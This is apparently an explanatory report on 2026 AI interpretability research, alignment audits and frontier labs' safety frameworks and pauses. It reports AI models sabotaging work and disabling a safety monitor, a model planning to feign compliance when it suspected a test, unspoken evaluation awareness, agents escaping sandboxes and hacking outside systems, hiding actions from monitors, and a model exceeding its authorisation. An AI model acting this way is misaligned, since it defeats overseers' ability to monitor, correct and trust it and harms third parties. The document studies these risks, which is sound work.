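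Hopes of understanding whole models revived in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged the evidence for superposition, the idea that models store unrelated concepts in overlapping groups of neurons. Cammarata, who helped propose that idea while at OpenAI, now works at Goodfire, a start-up that develops interpretability tools. He calls his essay a working hypothesis.

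The best-known evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model with a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape common to both. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that the neuron also responded to V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes had the opposite effect. Cammarata blames much of the remaining confusion on weaknesses in the model's design. When he retrained the model with later improvements but the same size and data, he could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer, up from almost none.

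In language models, he studied the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately, calling each side a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job and about 7% had two related ones. He could not yet explain the remaining 2–4%. He argues that some neurons look confusing because they pick up related jobs during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

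In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer one, using GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 2023 figure. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points, which is too small to explain the difference. Better tools may explain much of it, but so may a looser standard for what counts as one meaning.

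IBTimes UK reports that Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on how he treats weak activations and what he counts as one thing. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

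Hilton's figure and Cammarata's do not necessarily conflict. A researcher could label most of the neurons in a model and still have little idea how they combine to produce a decision. Nanda gave the example of a neuron for pointed objects that is harmless alone but part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Even GPT-2 XL, which is small by current standards, has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs.

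#### Follow-up studies

Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a few neurons matter at a time and that short descriptions can predict when a neuron will fire. In one test, the researchers kept the most active 7.8% of neurons in the parts of a model that were in use and switched off the rest. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

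In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose about twentyfold. So even if every neuron is readable, an investigator has far more of them to read in a larger model.

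Other researchers support a narrower version of Cammarata's claim. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron added "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem unrelated, but its effect is consistent. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so reading any one of them gives only part of the explanation.

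These results give researchers a good reason to study neurons directly again. They do not yet include a case where reading neurons revealed a safety problem that simpler methods had missed.

### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

After OpenAI's agents caused security breaches in summer 2026, the company considered buying the start-up Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand the breaches. Altman was especially interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

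The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, relayed further details from The Information's anonymous sources. A senior OpenAI executive had suggested paying over $5 billion for Goodfire, more than four times its February valuation of $1.25 billion, but the two companies did not agree on a purchase. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Anthropic had already invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

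In November, OpenAI instead made Goodfire one of four outside organisations that would assess its models from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish what they find. Working during training gives them a chance to influence a model while it is still relatively easy to change. But Goodfire also hopes to sell its technology to companies like OpenAI, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

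The proposed price shows only how much OpenAI wanted help with its models. A better way to find out whether the help works is to plant a fault in a model and see who can find it.

### Audits of models with planted faults

An alignment audit is a search for unwanted goals or behaviour in a model, usually done before release. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. The goal was to do whatever the model believed would score highly with the reward models used in training, even if users would not want it.

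The researchers first taught the model about invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general goal instead of separate habits.

The teams knew nothing about the goal. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three found it. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke the model into revealing the goal. Access helped, although the comparison is weak because only one team lacked it. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from interpretability and how much from the training data, because the same teams had both.

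Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used this model to test natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. They had AI agents look for the root cause of the model's behaviour. Agents given the descriptions did better than those with baseline tools, and could succeed without the training data. This is better evidence for interpretability itself, and it matters to outside evaluators, who may not see the training data. But the test covered only one model, with a goal that researchers had planted. A goal that develops gradually during ordinary training may be harder to find.

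#### The saboteur test

Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help build new ones, so a model inclined to sabotage the company would have many chances to do so. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the company's usual audit would detect such a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. The saboteurs were overt, meaning the researchers had not trained them to hide their behaviour from an audit.

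Petri, the automated auditing tool, generated about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge whether each of five models was a saboteur. He was right about all five. For the saboteurs, he put the chance of sabotage above 97% and said he would try hard to block a broad release. In one transcript, a user asked a model to repair a crashing safety monitor, and the model got it running again by making the monitor's detection functions return nothing.

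The automated auditor's scores and overall report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but averaging the scores hid the evidence. If ten of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest score 2, the average is 2.04, which nobody would notice. Bowman succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

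This audit examined behaviour, not activations, so its success is no evidence for interpretability. It shows how much investigators can find without interpretability when a model does not try to hide. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch. Treutlein and colleagues did not test saboteurs that deliberately do slightly worse work, have learned to hide their aims, or behave well whenever they recognise a test. Developers most need interpretability for these cases.

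### Unspoken evaluation awareness

One of the saboteur models came close to passing the audit. In a simulated exchange, an employee pressed it to release another model without permission. It wrote that the request might be a test and that refusing might win it trust and more freedom for later sabotage, and then it refused. The auditor could see the plan only because the model had written it down.

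Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, spoken or unspoken, that it is being tested. Researchers can count the spoken kind by searching a model's written reasoning, but they need to look inside the model to find the unspoken kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 during its pre-release audit, when descriptions of the model's activations sometimes indicated that it took the situation to be a test, although it did not say so. Anthropic found something similar when it audited Claude Mythos Preview. In transcripts from training, the model reasoned about how its work would be graded without saying so.

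Nobody can check these findings directly, because there is no independent record of what a model believes. The researchers instead checked whether the measurements changed as expected. Mentions of testing were more common in descriptions of test transcripts than of real use, and became less common after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. This is reasonable evidence that the method can compare sets of transcripts, but weaker evidence about how often the model recognises a test. The language model that writes the descriptions may infer from traces of artificial-looking text that the situation is a test, even if the model under study has not.

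Researchers can use steering to check more directly whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. They find directions in the model's activations that represent being tested, suppress them, and rerun the tests. If the model behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

Anthropic described such an experiment in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and risks published with the model. In several tests, suppressing the model's representations of being tested increased misbehaviour, but the rates stayed low and were usually no higher than those of Anthropic's previous models. The ordinary tests had therefore made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was. Anthropic released it anyway, with a more accurate account of its behaviour.

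Anthropic likewise included the findings on Opus 4.6 in its case for the model, which it went on to release. An accurate report is useful even when the decision stays the same, because it lets customers and outside researchers judge the other test results more carefully. But if a company never says how much hidden misbehaviour would make it delay a model, outsiders cannot tell whether the measurement could have changed its decision.

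### How close the 2027 target is

Public evidence does not show that interpretability can reliably detect most problems in a model. Amodei's statement is ambiguous because "by 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of that year, and he did not define "reliably" or "most". On either date, Anthropic would need results from many different faults, including some that models try to hide, but the published tests cover only a few faults.

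Small tests can establish little about how reliable an audit is. If an audit catches a share *p* of all faults, the chance that it catches *n* independent faults in a row is *p*^*n*. For each *n*, the table gives the lowest *p* at which the audit would still catch all *n* faults at least 5% of the time.

| Planted faults, all caught | Lowest detection rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
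| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

The saboteur test caught all three saboteurs, but its true detection rate for similar models could still be below half. An audit would need five successes in a row to support the claim that it catches most such models, and 29 to support a detection rate of 90%. Even then, the result would apply only to faults like the planted ones. Auditors also have to avoid flagging healthy models, because flagging every model would catch every fault.

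Events in 2026 were also discouraging. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* describes agents that escaped their developers' controls that summer, often without the companies noticing. The companies may not have been monitoring those agents' activations, so the escapes are not a clean test of interpretability, but they show that methods which work in a study had not become dependable protection. In his year-end priorities update, Lindsey still described improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that read activations as increasingly urgent.

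### From detection to prevention

The AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute's scorecard of AI developers, includes the objection that detecting a problem does not prevent it. The objection has some force, because there is no public evidence that an interpretability finding has stopped or delayed a release. Anthropic did postpone pre-training its next frontier model from November 2026 to January, but Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Mathur gives stronger security and better alignment as the reasons, not an interpretability finding.

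The best reply to the objection comes from root-cause analysis, which developers can use to change a model before they have to decide whether to release it. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations and found that the model represented the other language well before writing in it. In the Russian case, the model appeared to represent the user as a native Russian speaker. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

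The descriptions led the team to look for a cause in the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the answer in the original language. A developer that knows this can fix the examples. Just penalising Russian answers might hide the symptom while the model kept guessing where its users came from.

Unlike most of the audits, this case gave Anthropic something specific to correct in training. It was also an easy case, because the behaviour was obvious to anyone who read the answers and the cause was a plain mistake in the data. A tendency to deceive could have many causes, or come from rewards that also make the model useful. The developer may then understand the problem but have no acceptable way to remove it.

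Detection can also prevent harm directly if it happens while people are using the model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* that their research informed probes that Google uses against misuse of its Gemini models. Such a probe can flag a dangerous request in time for the company to block the answer. This is the clearest example here of interpretability changing a product, and it uses one of the simplest methods. However, the probes target misuse by people rather than hidden goals in the model.

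A company that keeps repairing a model until a detector stops flagging it may end up with a model that is still faulty. Suppose the detector misses a faulty model 10% of the time, and the company tries 20 repairs, none of which works. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one repaired model passes is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The company can reduce this risk by keeping a second detection method out of the repair work and using it only for the final check.

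## Rules that tie safety findings to training and release

A company that finds a dangerous ability in a model can keep training the model and then sell it. In a safety framework, the company decides how it will respond to such a finding before it has spent heavily on the model. Deciding early matters because the people who would have to withhold a finished model are usually the ones who approved the spending.

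### How a safety framework works

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that the core of a framework is two thresholds. The company sets one for a measurable sign of danger, such as how many realistic cyberattacks a model can complete, and another for a measure of its safeguards, such as how many attempted attacks its monitors catch. If the model crosses the first threshold, the safeguards have to meet the second. If they can't, the company should stop developing or releasing the model until they do.

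Thresholds need a margin because companies test only at intervals. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60%, and its score can rise by 15 points between tests. The company then has to act at 45%. If it waits for 60%, a model that scored 50% on one test could pass 60% before the next.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

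Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff write a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision. The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team matters because the procedure depends on having staff to write these reports.

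This procedure specifies who decides but leaves them to judge how much protection is sufficient. Companies can also rewrite the rules. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three such policies, the evaluation organisation METR found that all three included conditions for halting development and noted that developers might update the policies as they learned more.

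Some governments have given the frameworks legal force. Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit both sets of rules. Fining companies for violating their own frameworks makes their commitments more credible, but it also gives them a reason to commit to less.

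### Three companies' versions

The table compares the frameworks of the three developers that outside reviewers rate highest. The details about who makes decisions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind come from *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) and predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026 | Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting | Frontier Safety Framework |
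| Who decides | High-risk cases go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Leadership decides on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees it | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council, review and approve a response plan |
| Promise to pause alone | Dropped in February 2026 | Weakened, according to outside reviewers | Weakened, according to outside reviewers |

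The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people without shares in Anthropic who elect some of its directors. Referring a case to the trust brings in people who do not manage the product. OpenAI's board committee has a similar function, but it oversees a decision leadership has already made. Google DeepMind's councils bring in staff from outside the team that built the model, though those staff still work for the company.

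### Safety cases

Under a threshold rule, a company looks for signs of danger and may proceed if it finds none. A safety case instead requires the company to make a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release.

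According to Stelling and colleagues, developers usually argue that a model is unable to do the harm, that safeguards would stop it from succeeding, or that it is unlikely to try. Inability is the easiest to test, but that argument fails once a model is capable enough to do the harm. OpenAI cannot plausibly argue that its Astra models are unable to carry out serious cyberattacks, because it has rated their cyber capability as Critical. It has to show that its safeguards would hold or that the models would not attempt an attack.

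A safety argument based on several safeguards depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Suppose an agent in training can attack an outside system only by escaping its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and avoiding the monitors. If 1% of attempts beat the sandbox and 5% beat the monitors, 0.05% beat both, provided the failures are independent. But an agent skilled enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If half of the escapes go unnoticed, 0.5% of attempts succeed, which is ten times as many.

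Anthropic's 2025 policy required an "affirmative case" for some advanced models that identified the risks from misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them. OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" in guidelines published on 29 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

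The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards. They recommend removing training tasks that reward cheating, and blocking further progress if a model recognises tests too often. They also recommend storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and pausing a run automatically if there is a serious alarm. These measures would supply much of the evidence for a safety case about training, but the guidelines do not cover internal use or release.

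OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the conclusions. OpenAI's staff judge the company's own safety cases, with oversight from a board committee, whereas in the nuclear industry a regulator outside the company normally judges them.

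### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that rivals would continue development. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

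If a company is two months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six months, the pause delays the next level of capability by only two months, because the rival reaches it in the meantime. If the company has no lead, its pause causes no delay, and it may also lose customers and influence to a less careful developer.

Critics reply that every company can make this argument. If each will pause only when the others do, none will pause first. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors, and they warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause. Its reviewers called the changes "moving goalposts".

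The argument about rivals also applies better to some dangers than others. If several companies are about to release models that help people build weapons, one company's pause achieves little. But a company can prevent accidents in its own training and testing by pausing, even if every rival continues. OpenAI had an accident of this kind in July.

### The Hugging Face incident and the August pauses

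In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services that OpenAI did not name. About 700 agents took part, according to METR, which OpenAI allowed to investigate afterwards.

The attack happened during testing, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have prevented it. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. According to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had focused its monitoring on internal use and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools.

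OpenAI stopped several kinds of work, for different reasons. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. The framework sets thresholds for capabilities, not incidents, so the decision to stop was an emergency judgement.

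On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, then an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. It paused internal Astra work until that work met stricter security controls, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports. OpenAI was following a written rule in its framework, which required safeguards during development at that level. It also acted on preliminary evidence, as a safety margin requires. The rule did not specify the controls or the length of the pause, and many Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August.

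OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen and test its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it studied smaller runs. *Path to Astra*, a later OpenAI post, dates the restart to 28 August. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the incident and the evidence about Astra. It said it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework, which suggests that the framework did not specify when to stop or resume these runs.

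Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. The company had already replaced part of its monitoring with classifiers that examined the model's activations at every token it generated and automated investigators that followed up anything suspicious. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covered, a cost that a competitor without such a rule would avoid.

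Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were solid enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and saw no need to pause as long as the measures in the report held. The two companies' positions are compatible in principle, because OpenAI had just seen its safeguards fail.

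### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The new controls did not prevent another escape. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, citing OpenAI, reports that a research model in training exploited a network configuration error on 20 September and gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

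Under OpenAI's August procedure, an unresolved alarm gives staff a reason to stop a run. The company went further by stopping work on all its most capable models, which appears to have been management's decision. This was sensible because an error in shared infrastructure could affect many runs at once.

In late September, OpenAI also said that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". The model also fell short in how it told users what kind of work it had done. These are faults in behaviour, whereas the framework's thresholds concern dangerous abilities. OpenAI says it withholds models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, but it did not announce any score that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to reach.

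| When, in 2026 | Trigger | What OpenAI stopped | How long | Written rule or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | The attack on Hugging Face | Research use of frontier models with code or internet tools | Resumed in stages | Judgement |
| From 7 August | Astra might be Critical in cyber | Astra work without stricter controls | Until each workload met them | Written rule |
| Announced 18 August | The attack and the Astra finding | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Mainly judgement |
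| Until 28 August | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Start date not announced | Mainly judgement |
| 20 September | A model gained internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Mainly judgement |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority too often | That model's release | Permanent, with a successor in November | Judgement |

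These are actual decisions, so they come closer than most evidence to showing that safety measures have an effect. The company also lost research time because of them. But only the Astra restriction clearly followed from a rule that outsiders could have read beforehand. The others depended on managers who were willing to stop and were equally free to decide when to resume.

### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

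OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so both the training pause and the gap in Astra releases ended. The largest change in the meantime was that OpenAI cut off live internet access during frontier training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages that agents can use instead. OpenAI plans to keep this arrangement until better safeguards justify wider access, but it has not said which improvements would be enough.

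The company also placed its sandboxes inside virtual machines, which imitate separate computers, and cut the whole research cluster off from the internet. It extended monitoring to every internal use of frontier models with tools. A new "control room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each project to build its own off switch. Staff have 30 minutes to assess an alarm, so deciding what to do would probably cause most of the delay in an emergency.

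OpenAI tested the new defences by directing teams of agents to try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before resuming training, and reported that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out harder routes, and the models will become more skilled.

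Outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, also found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Before this discovery, a safety case that relied on monitoring would have been wrong even if OpenAI had written it honestly.

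The new model had dangerous abilities. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Critical for cyber capability and High for biology and chemistry. It was also the company's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, meaning it could speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI's framework permits releasing a model with these ratings if the safeguards are good enough, and the company said it had expanded monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

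It is less clear whether OpenAI had fixed the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg reports that, according to the company, the new model's documents follow users' directions more closely. This is weak evidence that the model stays within its authority, because an agent could produce a perfectly formatted spreadsheet and still open files it had no permission to use.

### How outsiders grade the rules

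Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a score, a supporting quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 combinations, so readers can dispute individual marks. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

A company that copied the best practice already in use in the industry on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The largest gap was in governance, where the best practices would have earned 75% but the median was 20%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero.

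The study found weaknesses that mattered in 2026. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and their plans for preventing loss of control consisted largely of future research. Many also wrote only that they "may consider" actions such as a pause. OpenAI's decisions in August and September fit this description fairly well, because the company paused but a reader of its framework could not have predicted most of what it did.

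The study assessed what the documents promised, so a low score does not prove that a company behaves badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that actual practice may differ and that scoring involves judgement. A company can follow good procedures without publishing them, and it can also ignore the good procedures it has published. The study also predates Anthropic's February rewrite, so the highest score belongs to a policy that Anthropic has since replaced.

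For the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey. The overall grades cover subjects such as current harms and military work, so the table also gives the grades for safety frameworks and for existential safety (preparation for AI that could threaten humanity).

| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered survey |
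|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The four companies that did not answer the survey ranked in the bottom four. They may have weaker practices, or they may have given the reviewers less evidence, and the grades don't show which. Small differences between letter grades also mean little, since OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score only 0.02 below the boundary.

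Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* also objects that the institute campaigns against catastrophic AI risk and chose several reviewers who share its concerns. A panel with different views might have given higher marks for existential safety. Mistral, a French developer, complained that the method penalises companies that publish model weights and leave customers to add safety controls. The panel's outlook matters less when comparing companies, since the same people graded all nine. Anthropic also came first under Stelling and colleagues' very different method, although its lead may partly reflect how much it publishes.

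Companies also report on their own promises. In July 2023, OpenAI and other developers made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. That autumn, OpenAI said it had met one by co-founding the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety standards. Anyone can confirm that the forum exists, but creating it was much easier than withholding a profitable model would be. The same account describes a Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. Either company needed the board's approval to release a model above a certain capability level, and GPT-4 was the first model the rule covered. The board gave Microsoft a say in the decision, though Microsoft also stood to profit from the release.

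### Nuclear power, aviation and learning by release

David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, came to believe the company was not careful enough to make such a policy work. He spent three and a half years there and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. After resigning, he published an essay in the Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Indian Express, he wrote that "the time for trial and error is over" and called for safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation.

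Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems emerge. He argued that the company was rushing from launch to launch while capabilities advanced faster than anyone's understanding of alignment. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. The 2026 pauses support the claim that OpenAI pauses when necessary, but two escapes in three months make it harder to accept that the company keeps its models' capabilities within what it can manage.

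Developers still have good reason to learn from release, because some faults are too rare to find in advance. Suppose a model fails badly in one of every ten million conversations. A company that tests 100,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. If the public then has 100 million conversations with the model, the fault will appear about ten times, and the company can repair it. Pre-release tests are also unreliable guides to real use, so even with more testing, developers would still need to monitor models after release.

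But those ten failures happen to real people. Learning by release is reasonable if the fault is a wrong answer that a user can correct, and reckless if it is an attack on a hospital. It also does not protect against accidents before release, which is when the Hugging Face attack and the September escape occurred.

Older industries developed their safety practices gradually by learning from accidents, as Stelling and colleagues point out. AI developers may not be able to do the same if a single accident could be irreversible, and their product changes more between versions than an aircraft does. Even without a complete theory of how a model works, they can still adopt the institutions that those industries developed, such as independent auditors, incident records and managers with authority to stop work.

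### Proposals for shared limits

An agreement between developers would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. If the best company outside the agreement is nine months behind, the leading companies can all pause together for up to nine months before it catches up. A company with a two-month lead that pauses alone can do so for only two months before it loses that lead.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) sets out three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, coordinate with one another on the pace of progress, and support global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it can carry out alone. Coordination depends on rivals, and an agreement among them to slow down may conflict with competition law unless governments permit it.

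In November, OpenAI proposed two principles for a common standard. The first would set changing limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, even if it is aligned, because people might be unable to control AI far beyond their understanding. The second would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI said its September pause had imposed a "real competitive cost" and that it could not tell whether other developers followed comparable standards.

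OpenAI suggested measuring capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. If it gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing between four equally likely options. If it gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, so a lower number means better prediction. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has published its progress over time.

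Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and improves fairly smoothly, so it is easier to set a limit on it than on a test that models suddenly begin to pass. But companies can't compare their perplexities if their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and gives each correct token a probability of 1/8, while another splits it into 1,500 tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4. Both assign the whole passage the same probability, 2^−3000, but their perplexities are 8 and 4. Developers could solve this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, using an agreed secret text.

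A harder problem is that predicting text is only part of what a model can do. A company could use post-training and extra computing power during use to make an agent much more capable without improving its perplexity. The agent would stay within the limit, but the limit would no longer serve its purpose. OpenAI therefore has good reason to make other evaluations a condition of using the measure, and those evaluations may end up mattering more than perplexity.

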